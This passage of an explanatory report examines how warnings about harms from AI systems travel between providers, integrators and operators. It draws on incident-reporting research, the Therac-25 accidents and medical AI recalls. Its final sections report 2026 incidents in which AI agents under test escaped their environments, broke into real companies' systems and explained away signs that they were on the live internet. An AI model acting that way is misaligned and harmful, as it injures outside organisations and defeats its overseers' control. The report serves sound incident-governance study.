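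Harm was harder to detect in mortgage lending. Dai and colleagues took real applications that three large US lenders had turned down in 2019 and simulated which applicants would complain. They searched 115 groups for those whose financially healthy members were turned down unusually often. At β = 1.2, the betting version needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, and the first groups it flagged faced 1.65 to 1.7 times the average risk. At β = 1.8, it needed roughly 4,600 to 16,400 reports. Biased reporting could also lead a test to flag the wrong groups. When applicants in the worst financial health complained most, a faster but less rigorous version of the test raised its alarm after 271 reports at β = 1.6, but the groups it flagged faced on average only 1.05 times the normal risk.

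### From complaints to action

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader case for pooling. It proposes that people affected by an AI system be able to report bad experiences with it, that an administrator combine the reports over time, and that certain results lead to action. It argues that individual reports reveal problems nobody thought to test for, and that combining them shows whether a problem comes from the system or is particular to one user.

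Dai, Raji and colleagues compare two US databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analyzing these complaints together, although outside researchers have found troubling patterns in them. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that are reported unusually often, and have found several. Both databases contain usable patterns, so Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to what administrators do with the reports.

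Their AI example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and, in some cases, encourage them to stop taking their medication. So many people posted examples online that OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai, Raji and colleagues count this as a success for informal pooling, but a partly lucky one, because the failures were easy to reproduce and often funny. They note that Reddit threads about users who developed delusions over weeks of conversation led to no comparable response, but acknowledge that this problem was probably also harder to fix.

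These are a few chosen cases, so they make the claim plausible but don't prove it. Dai, Raji and colleagues say that aggregation may be necessary but not sufficient for action, and that they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Social media seems likely to miss a subtle error about two medicines, because few customers would notice it and nobody would find it funny.

### What distorts a pooled count

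The vaccine analysis worked because somebody had counted the doses, but usually nobody publishes the equivalent number for AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents mixes how harmful a system is, how much people use it and how readily they report. It estimates how often chatbots responded badly to US users who raised suicide or self-harm. The number of bad conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total number of such conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%.

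These estimates extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the framework gives its own verdict a weight of only 59%. To deal with poor data, it compares one period with the next, so that constant biases cancel out, and gives no answer when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also finds that use is rising much faster than incidents across the industry, but warns that its incident index mixes actual harms with thwarted misuse and lawsuits.

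California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the news media. The two monthly series were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). The news-based count was flat, while the number of those incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount.

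The provider and the cloud hosts can count requests to M on their own machines, but usage data from the eight downloaded copies is missing. The sequential test can't start without those copies' share of use. Each operator could supply its part by sending the pool one number a month, with no customer data in it.

In the invented example, the pharmacy chain, the integrator and the hospital might all report the same hospital stay, which would set off the three-case alarm for one patient. In their self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's incident monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Entry counts can also be too low. Twelve entries in the AI Incident Database represented somewhere between 10,000 and 110,000 harms, mainly because a few of them described whole populations of users.

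The law has its own rules for grouping related incidents, but this arithmetic has to count each injured person as one case. A case number that follows the complaint from operator to integrator to provider would remove most duplicates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that analysis across many incidents needs common categories, without which two operators might file the same failure under different names. Somebody also has to check the cases, which takes time and reduces the pool's head start. Of the 1,991 myocarditis reports that Oster and colleagues started from, 208 did not meet the definition and another 157 lacked the information to decide.

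Publicity about a harm produces more reports of it. In the French drug-safety database, reports of rhabdomyolysis (a breakdown of muscle tissue) more than doubled after officials drew attention to it in 2001. In New Zealand, the thyroid tablet Eltroxin had generated 14 reports in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed its inactive ingredients, colour and taste, more than 1,400 arrived in 18 months, according to *The Nocebo Effect*, which attributes the surge largely to patients' expectations. A similar change to a French thyroid drug in 2017, amid heavy media coverage, led to about 32,000 patient-reported effects, 42% of all those collected that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*.

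Abraham and colleagues try to correct for this by dating incidents from when they happened and, in their study of deepfakes, by adjusting for the volume of Google searches on the topic. The sequential test still works when publicity raises reporting equally everywhere, because the groups' shares stay the same. It fails if the news names one group. If a headline about downloaded copies of M tripled the reports from their operators, that group's share would rise from 20% to 43%, and the test could flag the group because of the headline alone. Operators could also search any old logs they still have for cases from before the headline.

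A surge after publicity may be partly real, because people learn to recognise what they had overlooked. But news coverage is a less convincing explanation for the reports from Israel, where the Eltroxin tablets also changed, in 2011. Doctors there began to hear complaints, mostly about hormone imbalance, before they knew that the tablets were different, so they did not connect the two. An investigation later found that similar changes in Denmark in 2006 and New Zealand in 2007 had already led to hundreds of reports. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* blames gaps in the information the company gave the health ministry, which could otherwise have acted before the new tablets arrived.

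## Where does a warning get lost between one operator and the next?

Israeli doctors could have been ready for the changed thyroid tablets if the reports from Denmark and New Zealand had reached them. News of an AI harm has a similar distance to travel. Before a harm at one operator can protect another, six things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices the harm and suspects the AI system.
2. The operator records it, with the model version.
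3. The report reaches a party that can see that the cause lies in the model.
4. That party decides to warn the other operators.
5. The warning reaches the right person at each of them.
6. That person acts on it.

Suppose that in the invented example each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the rest. The 80% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real rates. The chance that a warning goes out is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If it does, each of the other 39 operators has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, chance of receiving it and acting on it. Each of them therefore has only a 26% chance of being safer after the incident.

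The first four steps happen once for all 39 operators, so if any of them fails, no operator hears the warning. That happens 59% of the time. The last two steps happen separately at each operator, so when a warning does go out, about 25 of the 39 act on it. On average, about 10 operators act, but an outcome near 10 would almost never occur.

Perfecting any one step would raise the overall figure from 26% to 33%. Perfecting one of the first four steps would raise the chance that anybody gets a warning from 41% to 51%, while perfecting one of the last two would only raise the number of operators who act when a warning goes out, from 25 to 31.

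A harm that recurs has several chances to lead to a warning. If three customers come to harm and the failures are independent, at least one case leads to a warning 79% of the time. This figure no longer holds if a step fails for a lasting reason, such as an operator having no form for recording AI errors or a provider never telling customers about harms, because repeated cases would then fail at the same step. Much of the evidence on the six steps points to reasons of this kind.

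### Noticing the harm and writing it down

Checking for AI errors is patchy even in radiology, where they should be easier to notice than in most fields because a doctor usually reads the same scan. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring their AI tools, mainly because the projects were still in early validation. The most common way of checking was to go back and compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports by hand.

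The sample is small, and everyone in it had experience with AI or an interest in it, so the average department may well do less. The interviews are also more than two years old. A broader study, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored their models after introducing them in 2024.

When a pharmacy customer asks a chat assistant about two medicines, no second reader checks the answer. Radiology could also lose its second reader if hospitals let AI report normal chest X-rays alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals could then no longer do the usual audits of disagreements between readers, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those scans.

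Outsiders tend to find the harms that operators don't look for. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts at the Athens Roundtable, a policy conference in London in December 2025. It concludes that AI incidents come to light too late, mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. The summary reports points that won support in the room and doesn't claim a consensus.

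Staff may notice an error without recording it. Some radiologists have an on-screen button to agree or disagree with the AI, but radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues said its use depended on the person. Some had no time, and those who did click tended to do so for errors and skip normal results, which leaves no count of the cases the AI read. Interviewees also had no settled definition of an "AI adverse event" and no clear procedure for escalating one.

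Formal reporting systems don't solve this either. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports about AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for the vast majority of them. Much of the basic information was missing, and more often than in reports on medical devices generally:

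| Missing from the report | AI devices | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| The date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |

A missing date is a serious gap when software changes often, because nobody can then look up which version was running. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that every report give the exact model and system version, which also lets investigators group incidents that the same system caused. But an operator may not know these details, because a provider can change its system without telling the organisations that use it.

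### Reaching somebody who can see the cause

A hospital that has recorded an error may have nowhere to send it. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the vendor had offered no advice on monitoring and no way to give feedback. Two others said that data-protection rules made it hard to share cases. Some departments worked around these problems by uploading anonymised scans to the vendor or putting up QR codes that open a form for the local AI lead.

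The report may then arrive at the wrong company. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, 81% of which used AI. Among those using generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside developer, 61% had tools from the company that supplies their patient-record system, and 29% had developed their own, probably by adapting a commercial model in most cases. A doctor's complaint about a bad summary may therefore go to a company that rents the model from another.

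According to the Athens Roundtable summary, confidentiality clauses typically stop the companies in such a chain from seeing each other's data. Nobody can then trace a fault to one part of the chain, and each company can plausibly blame another. This is the experts' impression, not a count of contracts, but it fits Cobbe and colleagues' observation that each party can see very little.

A report that reaches the provider may still contain too little detail to investigate. In the US device reports, the maker of a blood-glucose meter noted that one user refused to troubleshoot and another never replied. Logs can help. Ezell and colleagues mention that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation number so the company can find the exchange. But even full access doesn't always reveal the cause. After the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI could say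 only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

### Four routes for the same information

Schnurr describes two paths that safety information can take between companies. It can go directly from a supplier to the company that needs it, or link by link, with each company passing it to the next. Either way, it can travel unasked (a "push") or on request (a "pull"). In the invented example, the combinations look like this:

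| | Unasked | On request |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | The provider tells the pharmacy chain that version 3 understates the danger | The pharmacy chain asks the provider whether anyone else has reported the error |
| **Link by link** | The provider tells the integrator, which tells the pharmacy chain | The pharmacy chain asks the integrator, which asks the provider |

Requests work well for investigating an incident that has already happened, because the operator knows what to ask. But an operator that has never heard of a harm can't ask about it, so warnings have to be sent without a request. Schnurr notes that this burdens the supplier with maintaining a channel to every company downstream.

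The provider also has to know who the operators are to warn them directly, and it may never have heard of those that bought from an integrator, as the pharmacy chain did. The Athens Roundtable summary describes the same problem for investigators, who often cannot tell after an incident which system was involved, how somebody had modified it, or where else it might be running.

Schnurr therefore favours the link-by-link route, in which each company deals only with its existing contract partners. The paper concerns what suppliers should share under the EU's rules for high-risk AI, but the reasoning applies more widely. Its list of information suppliers could pass on includes serious incidents found in other systems that use the same component, which is what the other 39 operators of M would need.

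Every intermediary is another point where a warning can get lost. In the invented example, 20 operators deal directly with the provider, 11 besides the pharmacy chain are behind an intermediary, and eight run downloaded copies. If each link works 80% of the time, a warning from the provider reaches 80% of the first group, 64% of the second and possibly nobody in the third, since no chain of contracts leads to them. In that case, about 23 operators would hear of the harm and about 18 of them would act, compared with 25 in the simpler calculation. If an integrator forgets to forward the warning, all its customers miss it.

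Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from members of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The centre discusses drafts with its corporate members, regulators and civil-society groups, and says the members bear no responsibility for the contents. Large suppliers would benefit from the link-by-link route, which spares them from dealing with every company downstream, and from Schnurr's proposal to limit the legal duty to suppliers with a direct contract, which is a reason to read the recommendations with some care. The point about unidentifiable customers doesn't depend on the recommendations, and Cobbe and colleagues made a similar point in 2023.

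### Deciding to warn

Most of the evidence on whether providers tell others about harms concerns what they publish. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists the organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and makers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Mistral.

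Partnership on AI rated the leading organisations' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations "moderate" and that of the rest "limited". It found more public information than ever about how people use AI, but none that shows how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers voluntarily report some security incidents, privately or in public, but often overlook broader harms to users and society. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about other safety concerns. Someone who found a way to hijack M could probably report it more easily than someone who found that M gave a wrong answer about two medicines.

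*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The use and impact of models after release was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Interviews with developers for *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) suggest that such gaps exist partly because companies often give low priority to disclosures about things like training data and content-moderation labour, unless they help a product win customers or satisfy a regulator.

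None of this shows how often a provider finds a harm and doesn't warn its customers. A study of public documents would miss a fault warning that a provider emailed to every customer, and Partnership on AI says providers increasingly share information in private.

Company filings give a rough idea of how rarely firms report incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. In another 23 cases, a company revised its description of a risk to mention the technology, product or harm involved. Usually, the company left the text unchanged, revised it only in general terms, or did not cover that type of risk at all.

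These filings exist to inform investors, so a company may rightly leave out a harm that is small compared with its business. The study also took all its incidents from public databases, so it can't count harms that never became public. Still, companies that supplied the AI system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used it. If warnings follow the same pattern, the organisations closest to the harm are the least likely to give them.

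### Reaching the right person, who then has to act

A warning addressed to "the customer" might go to whoever signed the contract. Chow and colleagues heard that hospital trusts and regional imaging networks in Britain overlap and have their own AI strategies. One radiologist said that many trusts had no AI committee and didn't know who should sit on one. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists keeps a voluntary register of AI tools in use, which could help a sender work out whom to contact.

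Whoever receives the warning needs to know what to do with it. The Athens Roundtable summary says that many organisations have never tested their response plans. Staff may never have been trained, or may have forgotten their training, and rapid advances in AI can make the procedures obsolete. Aviation and nuclear operators, by contrast, have to rehearse emergencies routinely.

Organisations also seem to be losing confidence in how they respond to AI incidents. AI News reports a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, Stanford's annual review of the field, in which the share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025, and the share rating it "good" fell from 39% to 24%. These are self-ratings, so the drop could mean that responses got worse or that more organisations had discovered how weak their plans were.

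Whether people hear what came of a report also affects whether they report the next error. A radiologist told Chow and colleagues that coworkers reported more errors when they heard the outcome of earlier reports, and otherwise drifted back to their routine. If nobody tells the pharmacist in the invented example that the report led to a warning, the next wrong answer may go unrecorded.

### Why organisations keep quiet

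Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that lawsuits like those over social media addiction make the companies that best understand AI failures the most reluctant to document them. According to his *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), somebody who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and a company may have to hand over its own records of harm as evidence. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome.

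Many companies instead keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. Because these aren't labelled as incidents, a request for a company's incident records could miss them. This is one observer's account, but McGregor has spent eight years trying to get companies to share.

The Athens Roundtable experts added reputational damage and attention from regulators to the reasons for not sharing. They also mentioned competition law, since rivals worry that exchanging safety information could look like collusion. Schnurr lists trade secrets, which can include source code and internal documents, and notes that suppliers may regard even a component's performance figures as sensitive.

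Sometimes a company may have little reason to disclose a risk. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings never mentioned the relevant type of risk for 98% of incidents that damaged society at large, such as disinformation, compared with 33% of incidents in which a system malfunctioned or was attacked. They suggest that harms spread across the public cost the company little because they rarely lead to a claim against it.

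All these motives are plausible, but few people have studied them directly. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) notes that research on barriers to reporting comes mostly from cybersecurity and medicine, and that barriers particular to AI remain "underexplored". Nobody yet knows how much underreporting comes from fear of lawsuits and how much from the lack of a reporting form.

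### When caution makes sense

Some hesitation in passing on warnings protects other operators from bad information. Among the 943 device reports, Babic and colleagues found two classed as deaths. In both, the person reporting the death either had not indicated that the device caused it or had later said that it was unrelated. A maker that warned every customer based on that label alone would have raised two false alarms. After too many false alarms, operators might stop reading warnings or abandon a tool that was helping them.

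The Athens Roundtable experts worried that broad definitions of an incident would produce too much noise, and Schnurr worried that a flood of vague requests to suppliers would delay the legitimate ones. Details of a security hole can help attackers, so Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give the most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party. Logs may contain personal information, so Ezell and colleagues propose redacted versions for reports and fuller ones for investigators who ask.

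Privacy need not keep sites from learning from one another. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial at two sites of Britain's National Health Service, where software tracked each site's radiology tools and made their behaviour visible to both sites without exposing patient information. The trial ran in a simulated clinical environment, so it shows the method is feasible but not that it prevents harm.

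Most of the good reasons for secrecy concern material that a warning doesn't need. The two-sentence warning about M gives the version, the error and a precaution, without any customer names, logs or source code. The clear exception is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, because describing it may be dangerous until a fix exists.

Liability is harder to set aside, because a sentence saying that version 3 understates a danger could become evidence against the company that wrote it. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. A company that did only this could fix its own product without warning anyone else.

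## What has happened when warnings did not reach everyone?

Real cases show where news of a problem stopped spreading, and several are dated precisely enough to consider whether a warning would have changed anything.

### Hospitals that asked, and heard there were no other accidents

In the 1980s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25 radiotherapy machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machines contained no AI, but they all depended on the same control software, and the hospitals that used them kept separate records. The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent hardware that blocked the beam when something was wrong. AECL left much of that job to software in the Therac-25.

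Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive radiation overdoses from the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

| Date | Clinic | What the clinic heard about accidents elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Nothing, as this was the first. Its physicist asked AECL whether the beam could come out unspread, and AECL's engineers said it could not |
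| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Nothing about Marietta |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | AECL wrote that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage" |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | AECL staff said they knew of no overdoses, according to the clinic's physicist |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Only its own accident three weeks earlier |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | The Tyler accidents, which led to official action in spring 1986 |

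After the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to four American users on 1 August 1985 and asked them to check the position of one part by eye before each treatment, and to stop if a particular error message appeared with a wrong dose reading. It did not tell them that a patient had been hurt. AECL then blamed a faulty switch, changed it, and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Its engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault, and Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause.

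That reassurance also misled the staff at Yakima. When a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip, they looked for other explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad. They wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986, and AECL replied on 24 February that the machine could not have caused the injury. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. The physicist there later explained that, after such an improvement in safety, they did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned.

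AECL knew about the Hamilton accident, because it had recalled the machines over it. It is less clear what the company knew about Marietta. The patient there filed suit in November 1985, but AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had first heard of the injury in March 1986. FDA investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. Some of the false answers may therefore have come from AECL's bad record-keeping, though Leveson and Turner find it odd that its staff told Tyler they knew of nothing.

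By the end of January 1986, three clinics had each seen one suspicious burn, too few for any of them to see a pattern. A shared pool of reports that raised an alarm at the third case would have done so on the day Yakima wrote its letter, seven weeks before the first overdose at Tyler.

The warning could have described the signs, though not the cause, which nobody understood yet. At Hamilton the machine had stopped and displayed "no dose", and the operator had pressed the key to proceed several times. At Tyler the machine stopped and displayed 6 units out of the 202 requested, and the operator pressed the same key, because the machine often paused and nothing bad had ever come of it. The patient was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. An operator who knew that a low reading could accompany a burn might have checked on the patient first. It is doubtful that this would have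 saved him, because the first pulse may already have been enough to kill him.

The argument is much stronger for the second Tyler patient. The clinic took the machine out of service after the first accident, and an independent firm checked AECL's suggestion that the first patient had received an electric shock but found no fault. Convinced that the machine was sound, the clinic returned it to service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw the same message while treating the second patient, who died on 1 May. A physicist who knew of three similar injuries at other clinics would probably not have accepted a clean electrical test as enough evidence that the machine was safe.

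The Tyler physicist then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will by correcting a typing mistake very quickly. AECL reported the accidents to the FDA on 15 April, and on 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded that AECL send its users a new, adequate notice. These steps did not prevent the overdose at Yakima in January 1987, which came from a different software fault. Only stopping treatment would have prevented it, and AECL did not advise users to stop routine treatment until 20 February 1987, more than 20 months after the Marietta accident.

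A warning would almost surely have brought one further benefit. After its second accident, the Yakima clinic went back to the woman with the striped burn and found that she had a chronic ulcer, dead tissue under the skin and constant pain. Surgeons then repaired the injury. If the clinic had known what to suspect a year earlier, she might have been treated then.

News also had to pass from one product to another. The Therac-20 shared some of the Therac-25's code, though AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know this. Therac-20 users heard about the Tyler accidents informally, and a physicist at the University of Chicago decided to look for the same error. Ever since the centre acquired his machine, it had blown fuses whenever new students practised on it. The students' odd ways of editing had been triggering the same bug, and the Therac-20's hardware had stopped the beam each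 time. Nobody recognised the blown fuses as signs of the flaw until news of the deaths arrived. The physicist told the FDA, which told the other users.

In March 1987 users, regulators and AECL went through all six accidents together for the first time, and according to a Canadian regulator they agreed in one day on what to do. Until then, users had learned most of what they knew by talking to each other. Leveson and Turner credit the users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond.

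### Medical AI: reports without a count of uses

Investigators could recognise the Therac-25 accidents as a series because there were eleven machines and the burns were hard to miss. Nobody can currently do the same for medical AI. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews research on harm from AI in healthcare. In one study of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, 16% described harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. Another study found that 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA, or 4.8%, had been recalled.

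Neither study can be used to estimate risk, because the reports don't give the total number of exposures. The reports also rarely distinguish problems caused by the AI from those caused by the hardware, the data transfer or the way staff used the result.

A recall is closer to a warning, since it goes to the device's users and concerns a known fault. But a count of recalled products does not show how many patients had already been harmed or whether one hospital's complaint could have protected patients at another. A recall's official rating also depends on which accidents are known. The FDA put the Therac-25 recall after the Hamilton accident in Class II, for hazards unlikely to cause serious harm. In 1987, when six accidents were known, it rated the recall Class I, for products reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death.

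The 266 device reports include four reports of harm for each near miss, and that small share of near misses is suspicious. In a study at 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, reviewers examined 1,469 consultations in which staff had help from a language model, and judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). Sixty-seven of those recommendations made it into the final notes and 48 did not. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no serious adverse events related to the tool and no significant difference in how often treatment failed. When researchers counted systematically, then, they found that bad advice was fairly common but documented injury was uncommon, the opposite of the pattern in the device reports. The products are different, so the comparison is loose, but the most likely explanation is that staff who catch an error in time seldom report it.

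The Kenyan reviewers also found 118 consultations in which the model's help removed an existing risk. A hospital warned only about the 115 might have dropped a tool that was doing about as much good as harm.

Comparing hospitals is even harder when the software changes. Of the AI devices for radiology that Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention, 44.9% had gone through version updates, and the records only partly connect those updates to later adverse events. A more hopeful example comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which deployed one prediction model nationally. Researchers found that the model's alarms became less reliable over time, a decline they could easily have missed if the records had been scattered.

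The evidence on ordinary medical AI shows that harms happen and that makers sometimes recall products. It can't show how often one hospital suffered a harm that another already knew about.

### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing inside its own network got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face was not using the models, so it had no connection to the test. Neither company had all the information, because OpenAI had the agents' records and the damage was on Hugging Face's systems.

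The first signs appeared inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report. Around late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents using an improvised message board. They decided the test could continue. It is unclear whether they knew what the other team had seen.

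The intrusion took place around the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face detected it and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, stopped it two days later. On 16 July it disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to change their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew by then that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but not whose it was.

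OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the intrusion to the disclosure, so by that count OpenAI waited at most ten days after finding out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed the actual delay between discovery and disclosure as an open question that month, and argued that state law may not have required OpenAI to disclose the event. OpenAI (2026) says that its own security team discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face was already containing it when the two teams connected. The Record doubts that OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

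Others waited longer for a warning. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would continue to notify the owners of such services.

Hugging Face ended the attack without help, so an earlier call from OpenAI would have done little to stop it, but it would have helped with the investigation. Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through. The safety filters of leading commercial models blocked parts of that work, so the staff turned to an open-weight model. In August, according to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), Hugging Face was still pressing OpenAI for the agents' records.

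The warning of 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, had the best chance of preventing it, and it only had to travel from one part of OpenAI to another. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hugging Face's public notice did not stop the tests at once either. On 19 July, three days after the notice appeared, OpenAI's agents got into some of OpenAI's own internal systems. It would be unfair to expect the staff on call to have foreseen from a message board that another company would be attacked, but stopping one evaluation for a few days would have been a minor disruption by comparison.

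### What the disclosure led others to find

OpenAI's announcement had a much larger effect on its competitors than on Hugging Face. Anthropic gives the clearest account, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July, in a review that covered 141,006 test runs, it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July but could not reach one of them at first. The other two had not noticed the intrusions. It published its findings on 30 July and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

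This is the best evidence in any of these cases that hearing about another organization's harm helps a company find its own. Incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months came to light within three days, and Anthropic says it looked because of OpenAI's disclosure.

The two companies' problems had different causes. OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody had left open. If Anthropic had looked only for the same version, tools and input, as an operator might, it could have concluded that the news did not apply. Instead, it asked more broadly whether its models had ever reached the internet during a test, which turned out to be the right question.

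Anthropic first used AI agents to find the relevant records, but the agents missed a set of them. Its staff found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently. They then scanned about 481 million records, a scale few operators could match, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. They found no other incidents as serious.

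Other reports followed quickly. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that two models had taken 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations during its tests in July (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Meta disclosed an incident the same week. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a general pattern in which developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

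### Four customers of one test supplier

Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's all happened in test environments that Irregular, an Israeli start-up, had built or run. So did an incident that OpenAI reported on 4 August, separately from Hugging Face, according to EDRM (2026), a group for legal-technology professionals. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, again during tests by Irregular. This is the closest thing to a well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which separate customers of one AI product met the same harm one after another, although the customers shared the test environment and each brought its own model.

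The customers wrongly believed that the environment was cut off from the internet. Irregular called Meta's incident the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The causes at Google look similar. In one of Anthropic's tests and one of Google's, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model targeted the real one.

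As far as anyone has disclosed, the incidents involved Anthropic in January and again from April, then Google in May. Nobody sent a warning because nobody knew about the open connection. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular had noticed it before the July search. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Irregular's statement that the relevant developers heard in late July. A supplier that knows all its customers can reach them within days, but the provider of M could do so for only half of its 40 operators.

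It is fairly clear that a warning would have helped. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and Irregular later isolated them by cutting off internet access for every model it tests. If somebody had read the January record in January, Irregular could have closed the connection before Anthropic's and Google's later tests. It is uncertain whether Google's environment had exactly the same fault.

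An incorrect account of the cause could also have led some developers to dismiss a warning. The Next Web and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) both attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to Irregular's environment, but OpenAI describes that test as internal. A developer that had never hired Irregular and relied on these articles might have decided it had nothing to check.

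On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how its models behave. After weeks of further work, it withdrew part of that description. The models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and Claude Mythos 5 was the worst. In a simulation of its incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic admits that it overstated its first claims because it wanted to disclose quickly.

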